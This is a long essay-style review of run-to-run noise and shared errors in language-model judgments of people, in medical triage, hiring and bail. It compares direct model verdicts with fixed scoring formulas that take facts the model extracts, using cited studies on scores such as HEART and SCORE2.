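*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of .68 between the errors of separate runs of the same model on forecasting questions, which makes ten runs equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, from .74 to .82, between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

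These figures probably overstate how many mistakes the models share. If an event with a true probability of 60% doesn't happen, every well-informed forecaster is off by 60 points, and no better group could have avoided the error. In the résumé study, a careless human label makes all 20 models look wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) similarly argues that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts, even if nothing else connects them.

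Still, adding people to a group of judges seems to improve its ratings more than adding models does. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a study of advertisements, GPT-5's ratings matched the participants' average opinion about as well as two randomly chosen participants did. Adding more people improved the match substantially, but adding more models helped only a little. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that a group of five judges did better than one, but where the models shared a standard that differed from the human one, enlarging the group only brought it closer to the models' standard.

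### Disagreement as a sign of doubt

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers should stop trying to make models give identical answers, because a fixed verdict hides how close a case was. It prefers what it calls distributional reproducibility, where individual answers may differ but the frequency of each answer stays the same from day to day.

A hospital can measure how much a model's answers vary between runs without letting that variation decide a patient's case. For example, it can run the model ten times, record that seven runs chose the urgent queue, and apply a fixed rule to that number.

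One such rule is to accept a verdict only when enough answers agree. *Beyond human gold standards* tested this with models that extracted facts from research abstracts. Requiring more agreement raised accuracy on the accepted answers to nearly 100%, but left more abstracts without an answer. With patients, a stricter rule takes more staff time, because a person has to judge everyone the rule leaves undecided.

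A few runs give only a rough idea of how close a case is. Suppose a hospital refers every patient on whom five runs split three to two. It would refer 63% of patients whose true chance of a yes is .5, 44% of those at .7, and 8% of those at .9. If it instead referred every patient on whom the five runs disagreed at all, it would refer 94% of those at .5 but also 41% of those at .9.

Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that a judgment is accurate, as Shyr and colleagues found with ChatGPT-4. Comparing different models should give a better warning of errors than comparing runs of one model, because it can expose an error that one model makes every time, but it will still miss errors that all the models share.

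### The evenly split person

Some people's averages stay near .5 no matter how many times the model is run, so a hospital or employer has to decide their cases some other way.

When the stakes are high, the obvious choice is to refer the case to a person. For a similar reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues report a tied vote as undetermined rather than resolve it arbitrarily. A doctor who receives the split along with the case knows that the record alone did not settle the matter. The doctor's judgment will be noisy too, but the doctor can examine the patient or ask a question, which adds information that another run cannot. Referral works only if staff have time for it.

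A hospital could also break ties with a default, such as sending every patient whose verdicts split evenly to the urgent queue, on the grounds that rushing someone unnecessarily does less harm than leaving an urgent case to wait. This rule treats all such patients alike, and the hospital could defend it openly, unlike a verdict that depended on how the software happened to break the tie. In the study of liver surgery, ties went to whichever grade occurred first, a rule that is repeatable but has no medical justification.

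The remaining choice is to draw lots, which makes sense only when there are more people with equally good cases than places. The employer should hold the draw only once and keep the result.

### Whether variation should be removed at all

The argument for removing noise is that people with the same facts should get the same treatment. If two patients have identical records and only one joins the urgent queue, nothing about the patients explains why the other waits longer. Consistency also makes discrimination easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, note that when every outcome follows from one algorithm's ranking, an investigator knows to examine that algorithm.

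The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman challenged this view in 2022. They argue that a single employer who rejects a qualified applicant for an arbitrary reason does not morally wrong the applicant, as long as the reason is not something like race. In their view, the applicant is wronged when many employers use the same tool, because the same mistake then shuts the applicant out everywhere. Creel and Hellman suggest choosing at random, for each decision, among several models that perform about equally well.

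Suppose ten employers use the same model, which would shortlist an applicant in 45% of runs. If each employer runs it once at an ordinary temperature, the applicant has a 99.7% chance of getting at least one interview. If all ten instead use the model's majority answer to make the verdict repeatable, the applicant gets no interviews.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers filling the same job from the same applicants. Each employer picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen applicants independently at random.

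Hedden and Raghavan reply that jobs matter more than interviews. If there are 90 jobs for 100 people, ten people will go without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. The runner-up in a shared ranking can still get a job, because the top candidate takes one and leaves the pool. On this view, variation changes who misses out but not how many. The reply is weaker for loans, because a lender that sees too few acceptable borrowers can lend less, and for interviews that are useful as practice.

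Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, give a different argument for randomizing, one that doesn't depend on how many people miss out. They start from the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, in which someone who deserves or needs a scarce good has a claim to it. Giving the good to a person with a slightly stronger claim overrides the weaker one, while a lottery in which stronger claims get better odds gives everyone with a claim a chance. They add that predictions are uncertain, so a strict ranking may treat errors as real differences.

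Brad Hooker argues against Broome that a lottery can itself be grossly unfair. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has a 1% chance, it would be terrible for the second to win the draw. Jain and colleagues accept this and propose a lottery only near the cutoff. With 200 applicants and 50 places, the top 25 would get places outright and the next 50 would enter a draw for the other 25. In Swiss data on unemployed people, about 63% of places went to people who in fact stayed unemployed for a year when no lottery was used. A partial lottery of this kind lowered that share by only 0.8 percentage points.

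They also tried a version that resembles repeated runs of a language model. They trained 11 models on different samples of the data, gave places to everyone all 11 selected, and held a lottery among the rest, with odds that depended on how many models selected each person. With one type of model, the loss was 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for an equally large lottery around the cutoff.

Hedden and Raghavan object that Broome gives no argument for weighted lotteries beyond finding them plausible, and that fairness may require giving a job to whoever has the strongest claim. Even if the ideal chances were 90% and 10%, guaranteeing the job to the stronger candidate would be closer to that ideal than a coin toss. This objection is strongest when one candidate is clearly better. It gives no reason to prefer a fixed verdict to a draw when no available evidence can separate the two candidates.

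Neither argument for randomness justifies leaving a language model's noise as it is. Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery, because nothing guarantees that it spreads bad outcomes according to people's claims. The same objection applies to a language model, because its 45% may reflect the wording of a prompt more than the applicant's merit. They also exclude criminal justice from their argument, since a court must judge each defendant without comparing them to others. Diagnosis is similar, because diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed correctly.

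Researchers also disagree about accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that when several employers adopt the same algorithm, their hires can be worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own method. Separate judgments together contain more information than one shared judgment. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a single algorithm can average all the separate ones. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, employers who shared such an average made the best hires, those with separate algorithms came a close second, and those who shared one ordinary algorithm came last. The simulations gave each algorithm independent errors, so the advantage would be smaller with language models.

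Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to uniform decisions is that they limit what employers can learn. An employer who always rejects a certain kind of applicant never finds out whether the rejections were mistakes, and if all employers share one algorithm, nobody else finds out either. Random noise would occasionally let such an applicant through, but a better way to learn is to use an algorithm that raises the scores of candidates about whom it has little data. In a study that Hedden and Raghavan cite, based on interview and hiring records from a Fortune 500 company, such an algorithm selected a more diverse group than algorithms that simply took the candidates with the highest predicted scores.

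## Letting the model supply facts to a fixed formula

Temperature settings, fixed prompts and averaging all leave the verdict to the language model. A hospital or employer can instead have an ordinary program calculate the verdict, and use the model only to read the records or help write the program's rule.

Relying on a model's own knowledge of a formula is not enough. In *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, Heston and Hwang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the revised Geneva score, which estimates how likely a patient is to have a blood clot in the lungs by adding points for findings such as recent surgery, a fast heart rate or an earlier clot. When they listed the findings without naming the score and asked for a weight for each, the model gave the exact published weights in all 20 attempts.

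They then described all 384 possible combinations of findings and asked the model to call each one low, intermediate or high risk. One wording stated whether each finding was present or absent. The other listed only the findings that were present and added that the rest were absent.

| | Every finding listed | Only present findings listed |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed between two identical runs | 26.6% | 22.9% |
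| Agreement with the official category | 41.7% | 62.6% |
| Officially high-risk profiles that the model called low risk | 24.2% | 1.4% |

The prompt did not specify the Geneva score, so a category that differs from the Geneva result is not necessarily wrong. But when the model showed its reasoning, it named a Geneva score 91% of the time, and with the first wording only 53% of the totals it attributed to that score were correct. In Heston and Lewis's older study, ChatGPT-4 used different weights in each session, whereas Opus 4.8 could state the right weights but did not apply them reliably.

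There are three ways to hand the calculation to a program:

- **Extraction.** The model reads each record and returns a list of defined facts, which a fixed formula combines.
- **Regression.** Researchers collect many of the model's verdicts, fit an equation that predicts them, and use the equation in place of the model.
- **A frozen rule.** The model writes a scoring rule once, and the hospital or employer applies that rule unchanged to everyone.

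### Extracting the facts for a chest-pain score

The HEART score helps emergency doctors decide which patients with chest pain can go home. It gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, electrocardiogram (ECG), age, risk factors and troponin, a blood marker of heart damage (Ashburn, O'Neill and colleagues, 2021, *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*). A total of 0 to 3 means low risk.

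Scoring the history item requires judging how suspicious the patient's account sounds. Brandberg, Sundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out*, replaced that judgment with three yes-or-no facts: the pain is in the centre of the chest, exertion or emotion brings it on, and rest or a nitrate drug relieves it. A patient gets 2 points if all three are true, 1 if two are true, and 0 otherwise.

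Suppose a note describes a 58-year-old smoker with high blood pressure who developed pain in the middle of the chest while walking home after a large dinner. The model fills in the middle column of the table, and the program applies the formula to those entries.

| Item | Facts from the note | Points |
|---|---|---|
| History | Central pain: yes. Brought on by exertion: yes. Relieved by rest: not mentioned | 1 |
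| ECG | Nonspecific changes | 1 |
| Age | 58 | 1 |
| Risk factors | Smoking, high blood pressure | 1 |
| Troponin | Normal | 0 |
| Total | | 4 |

The doubtful fact is whether the walk or the dinner brought on the pain. If the model answers "exertion" in 70% of runs, the total in those runs is 4 and the patient stays for tests. In the other 30%, the total is 3 and the patient counts as low risk. Two runs then disagree 42% of the time, so the formula has removed none of the noise. For a 40-year-old with a normal ECG and otherwise the same facts, the total would be 1 or 2, which is low risk either way. Noise in the extracted facts therefore changes the verdict only when a doubtful fact can move the total across a cutoff.

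The more inputs a formula has, the more likely noise is to change at least one of them. If a formula has ten yes-or-no inputs and the model returns its usual answer for each in 99% of runs, two runs will differ on at least one input about 18% of the time.

A narrower definition helps. If the model is told to count exertion as the cause whenever the pain began during physical activity, the answer for this patient is yes. That may be medically wrong, but the same answer applies to every patient whose pain began while walking.

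The note also doesn't mention whether rest relieved the pain. Software could count that as a no, but *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) found it dangerous to count missing facts as normal. In 1,200 invented emergency cases covering six medical scores, doing so placed 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category.

Vera Zúñiga's own system has the model mark each fact as present, absent or unknown and quote the words that support it. The program rejects any claim whose quotation is not in the note, calculates every total still possible, and asks the clinician about a missing fact only if the answer could change the category. For the patient above, if exertion brought on the pain, the total is 4 or 5, depending on the unknown effect of rest. Both totals mean moderate risk, so the program doesn't ask. If exertion did not bring on the pain, the total is 3 or 4, which fall in different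 categories, so the program asks.

This system put 99.4% of patients in the right category and 0.1% in one that was too low. It asked 0.92 questions per case, about half as many as a system that asked about every missing fact. But the model would quote the same words for either reading of the walk after dinner, so the quotation check cannot determine which reading is right.

Real records often lack the facts needed for the formula. Of 584 published case reports, only 52% contained enough information to determine the category, and for the HEART score only 13% did.

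Chen and Xiao also tested a simple program that looked for listed skills, tasks and years of experience in each CV. None of its comparisons changed with the layout, because every version of a CV kept the phrases the program was looking for. This doesn't show that an employer could do without the language model, since real applicants describe the same skill in many ways and language models are good at recognising it.

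### Direct verdicts compared with extraction

*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison, because the models gave the facts and their direct verdicts in the same answers. Eleven models read 30 invented outpatient notes in Portuguese and English, listed each patient's risk factors, and assigned a category of cardiovascular risk. For 20 of the patients, the category should follow from SCORE2, a European formula for the risk of a first heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years.

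The models extracted the formula's inputs almost perfectly. Yet on those 20 patients, their own categories agreed with the cardiologists' at weighted kappas of .15 to .61. When the researchers put each model's extracted facts into SCORE2, agreement rose to between .85 and .90. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest model, rose from .15 to .87, close to the best model's .90. A hospital that used extraction could therefore change models with much less effect on its patients.

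The test put direct verdicts at a disadvantage, because the models had to recall a complicated equation from memory and calculate it without help. The cardiologists' categories also followed the SCORE2 guideline, so the study measured how well a model reproduces a formula rather than its ability to predict heart attacks.

*Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) used the real documents of 255 heart patients in Germany. It compared three risk scores from four sources with the scores that expert cardiologists worked out from the same documents. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

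| Source of the score | Agreement with experts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Six models, direct answers | .32 | 5.81 |
| Models extract facts with help from published literature, program calculates | .39 | 1.85 |
| Models extract facts with definitions written by experts, program calculates | .78 | 0.89 |
| Treating physicians | .31 | 1.34 |

Most of the gain in agreement came only with the experts' definitions, not with the formula alone (second row). HAS-BLED, a bleeding score, counts high blood pressure only above 160, for example, but models answering directly often gave the point to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled. The formula alone did fix the arithmetic. On EuroSCORE II, the most complex score, five of the six models' direct answers matched the facts they had stated in at most 16% of cases.

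Vera Zúñiga also tested a stronger alternative, in which Claude Opus 5.5 read the notes, asked questions, ran the calculator and decided when to answer. It was right in 99.6% of cases, about the same as the fixed program with a smaller model extracting the facts. On messy notes, Opus did slightly better than the program, at 99.8% against 98.6%. When the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or none, Opus did worse, at 83.5% against 87.0%, and in 2.7% of cases it answered before it had enough facts to determine the category, which the program never did.

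All three studies measured accuracy, but none reports how often identical runs gave the same patient a different score, so there is little evidence that extraction reduces noise in judgments of people. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched ten patient notes for identifying details five times at temperature zero, and its accuracy (F1) stayed between .905 and .910. This suggests that extraction may be consistent across runs, but finding a name takes less interpretation than deciding what brought on a pain, and the overall score can stay steady while results for individual items change.

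Ul Haq and colleagues' hiring study used a fixed calculation to turn the models' grades into scores, but nearly one in five places on GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlists still changed. The study did not include direct verdicts, so it cannot show whether they would have varied more.

*Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (Nguyen and Ghose, 2026) measured both stability and accuracy, but on summaries of documents. Four models either rated each summary directly or answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions, which a statistical model trained on human ratings turned into a score. With the checklist, agreement between different models rose from .84 to .96, on a scale where 1 means identical scores. Agreement between identical runs was already high, so it rose only from .97 to .98.

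The trained formula also came closest to the human ratings. For one of the four qualities, simply counting the yeses was less accurate than asking directly. These measures somewhat overstate how good the trained formula is, since a formula that keeps its scores near the average will give consistent scores and avoid large errors even if it is poor at telling good summaries from bad ones.

### Replacing the model with an equation

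The second method uses Goldberg's idea of modelling a judge, with a language model as the judge. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) built 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers from every combination of a set of attributes, and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored all 172,800 pairs three times on a ten-point scale. The researchers then fitted a regression to the average scores and recovered the weight the model gave each attribute.

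| Difference from an ideal freelancer | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No past projects, ratings or badge on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work for an on-site project | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |

An employer could replace the model with a formula that starts from the ideal freelancer's score and adds up the effects. Someone with too little experience and no record on the platform would always lose 3.45 points.

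The equation explained 90% of the variation in the scores. Nearly all of the other 10% must come from consistent behaviour that a simple sum misses. For example, the model penalised inexperience slightly less when the freelancer had an Arabic name. Noise can account for at most about 0.5% of the variation, because only 2.48% of the pairs got different scores in the three runs, and never by more than one point.

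For this model and these tidy profiles, the equation would therefore barely improve consistency between identical runs. It would protect the employer from other changes, such as an update by the provider or a new page layout. It also makes the weights visible. The model marked freelancers down for charging less than the client offered, and an employer who disagreed could delete that term. Nobody tested whether the equation or the model picks better freelancers.

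The researchers had put the attributes into the profiles themselves, so they knew the equation's inputs. With a real CV, a person or program has to extract the attributes first, which brings back the noise of the first method. The weights also depend on how the model is asked. When it ranked profiles side by side, it relied more on skills and on social characteristics such as gender and ethnicity.

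### Rules that a model writes once

The third method uses the language model only before patient scoring begins. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system in which a language model proposes yes-or-no rules about patients. A conventional program tests the rules on patient data, discards those that predict poorly or duplicate others, and keeps a short checklist. Each rule that applies adds one point, and a patient whose total reaches a cutoff counts as high risk.

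One of its checklists predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis. It has four rules:

- lung function at least 15% below the best of the last five years;
- lung function at or below 50% of the expected value;
- lung function at or below 30%;
- at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home.

Two points mean high risk. A nurse can apply the checklist by hand from recorded measurements, so the verdict doesn't involve a language model and identical records always get identical scores. Giving each item equal points reduces accuracy only slightly, as Dawes's work would suggest. Across eight prediction tasks, AgentScore did better than other methods of building such scores and about as well as more flexible statistical models.

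When a model writes the rule, the result can vary from one run to the next. In *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), models scored the severity of each disease three times. The standard deviation of the three scores averaged 2.02 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.16 for the most consistent model. Freezing one set of scores applies the same rule to every patient, but the rule still depends partly on chance.

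A shared rule can make different models' ratings agree much more closely. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested answers to biomedical research questions. Different models' ratings of the answers correlated at .35 when each model rated freely and at .82 when all used the same fixed checklist.

A frozen rule can also be consistently wrong. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared six human-written checks for a kind of report with twelve model-written ones. Both sets caught every flawed report. The human checks passed 96% of the correct reports, but the model's passed only 4%, mostly because they required content that the reports were never supposed to contain. The result was nearly the same with other models as judges. Before freezing a rule for patients or applicants, someone has to test it on cases with known outcomes, as AgentScore does.

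### A worse record should never help

Besides giving repeatable scores, a formula can guarantee that an additional risk factor never lowers a person's score. This property, called monotonicity, holds if every risk factor adds points.

Language models offer no such guarantee. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to release 1,560 real suspects on bail, and repeated the question for each suspect with five worse criminal records and five better ones. At temperature zero, the answer for 78 suspects (5%) moved the wrong way in at least one version, so a suspect could gain by having committed more crimes. Most of these changes were to or from "undecided", and only ten cases switched between yes and no.

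In a newer and larger test of Claude Opus 4.8, Heston and Hwang compared 12,738 pairs of profiles in which one patient had all of the other's findings and at least one more. The model put the patient with more findings in a lower risk category in 2.3% to 3.3% of pairs, depending on the run and the wording. No set of positive weights could produce these reversals. Ordinary noise probably explains some of them, since about a quarter of the model's verdicts changed between identical runs. Noise is less likely to explain the bail verdicts at temperature zero, although OpenAI's models varied slightly even at that setting.

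Not every formula has this property. A regression can give a risk factor a negative weight if it overlaps with other factors, and a more complex statistical model needs special constraints to guarantee the property. The guarantee also applies only after the facts are coded. If a language model extracts the facts, a sentence about a new offence could cause it to miss an old one, and the total could fall.

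### Formulas in use are noisy too

Two people often code a formula's inputs differently for the same patient. In *HEART Score Agreement Between Attending and Resident Emergency Medicine Physicians* (Mosley, Davis and Truax, 2025), a senior doctor and a trainee independently scored each of 75 patients with chest pain. In 18.7% of cases, one doctor's total meant low risk and the other's did not. Kappa was only .26.

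The two doctors put 24% of patients on opposite sides of the cutoff when they had only the question "What is the HEART score for this patient?", and 8% when they also had a standard form. The second group had only 25 patients, so the improvement could be due to chance. In that group, the ECG caused the most disagreement, followed by the history. Ashburn and colleagues also report poor agreement on the score, and point out that choosing between "slightly" and "moderately" suspicious is entirely subjective.

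Roeschl and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. The treating physicians' scores agreed with the experts' scores no better than the models' direct answers did. Some physicians may have forgotten the exact definitions or copied a score from an earlier visit.

Brandberg and colleagues had patients answer questions about their history on a tablet, which removed the doctor's interpretation. This makes the coding repeatable but not necessarily correct. In earlier work by the same team, patients' answers matched doctors' records well for conditions such as diabetes, but much less well for details such as whether rest relieved the pain.

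Even with perfect inputs, the result depends on which formula the hospital chose. Brandberg and colleagues calculated four chest-pain scores for the same 838 patients.

| Score | Patients rated low risk | Of these, had a serious heart problem within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| D-HEART (HEART with a repeat troponin test) | 416 | 4 |
| HEART | 406 | 6 |
| EDACS-ADP | 346 | 4 |
| T-MACS | 286 | 2 |

For each score, about 99% of the patients rated low risk had no serious problem. Yet D-HEART rated at least 130 patients, or 16%, as low risk when T-MACS did not. That minimum assumes D-HEART cleared everyone T-MACS cleared. Part of the disagreement comes from T-MACS's stricter cutoff, which also missed fewer problems. In 2020, Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun described the general problem that formulas with about the same accuracy can still disagree about one person.

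### Facts that nobody listed

A fixed formula cannot use a fact that is not one of its inputs, even if that fact is decisive. Meehl gave the example of a man whose habits suggest that he will go to the cinema tonight, but who has just broken his leg. A formula based on his habits will still predict that he will go.

A formula can also give a listed fact too little weight. In the HEART score, a raised blood troponin level, which is clear evidence of heart damage, adds at most 2 points, so a patient with one can still total 3 and qualify as low risk. Ashburn and colleagues call sending such a patient home untenable.

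One solution is to write the exceptions into the rule. The HEART Pathway, a later version of the score, never rates a patient as low risk if they have known coronary disease, signs of poor blood flow on the ECG or a raised troponin, whatever the other items add up to. In a study of 8,474 patients, it rated 30.7% as low risk, and 0.5% of those had a serious cardiac event within 30 days. Fixed exceptions don't make the rule less consistent, but they cover only facts that somebody foresaw.

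A hospital could also let a language model decide when the formula should not apply, but Ferreira Santos and colleagues' study shows that this can bring back a lot of noise. SCORE2 does not apply to patients with certain conditions, such as diabetes, and the models had to recognise these cases. Four of the eleven models never declared a false exception, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly excluded 55% of the patients to whom the formula applied. The prompt did not include the detailed list of exceptions, which would probably help.

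Even rare false exceptions can make verdicts inconsistent. If, for each patient, a model wrongly set the formula aside in 5% of runs, and this always changed the verdict, two runs on the same patient would disagree 9.5% of the time. That is slightly more than the disagreement Bellibatlu and colleagues measured in Claude Haiku 4.5's direct verdicts.

It is safer for the model to flag an unusual fact without changing the score, and for a doctor to decide what to do about it. Any noise in the doctor's decisions then affects only the flagged patients. If the same kind of fact keeps appearing and proves important, the hospital can add it to the formula. The hospital can also allow only exceptions that lead to more care, so that a false flag wastes staff time but does not send a sick patient home.

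Employers have no such harmless direction. When a shortlist has five places, an exception that lets one applicant in pushes another out.
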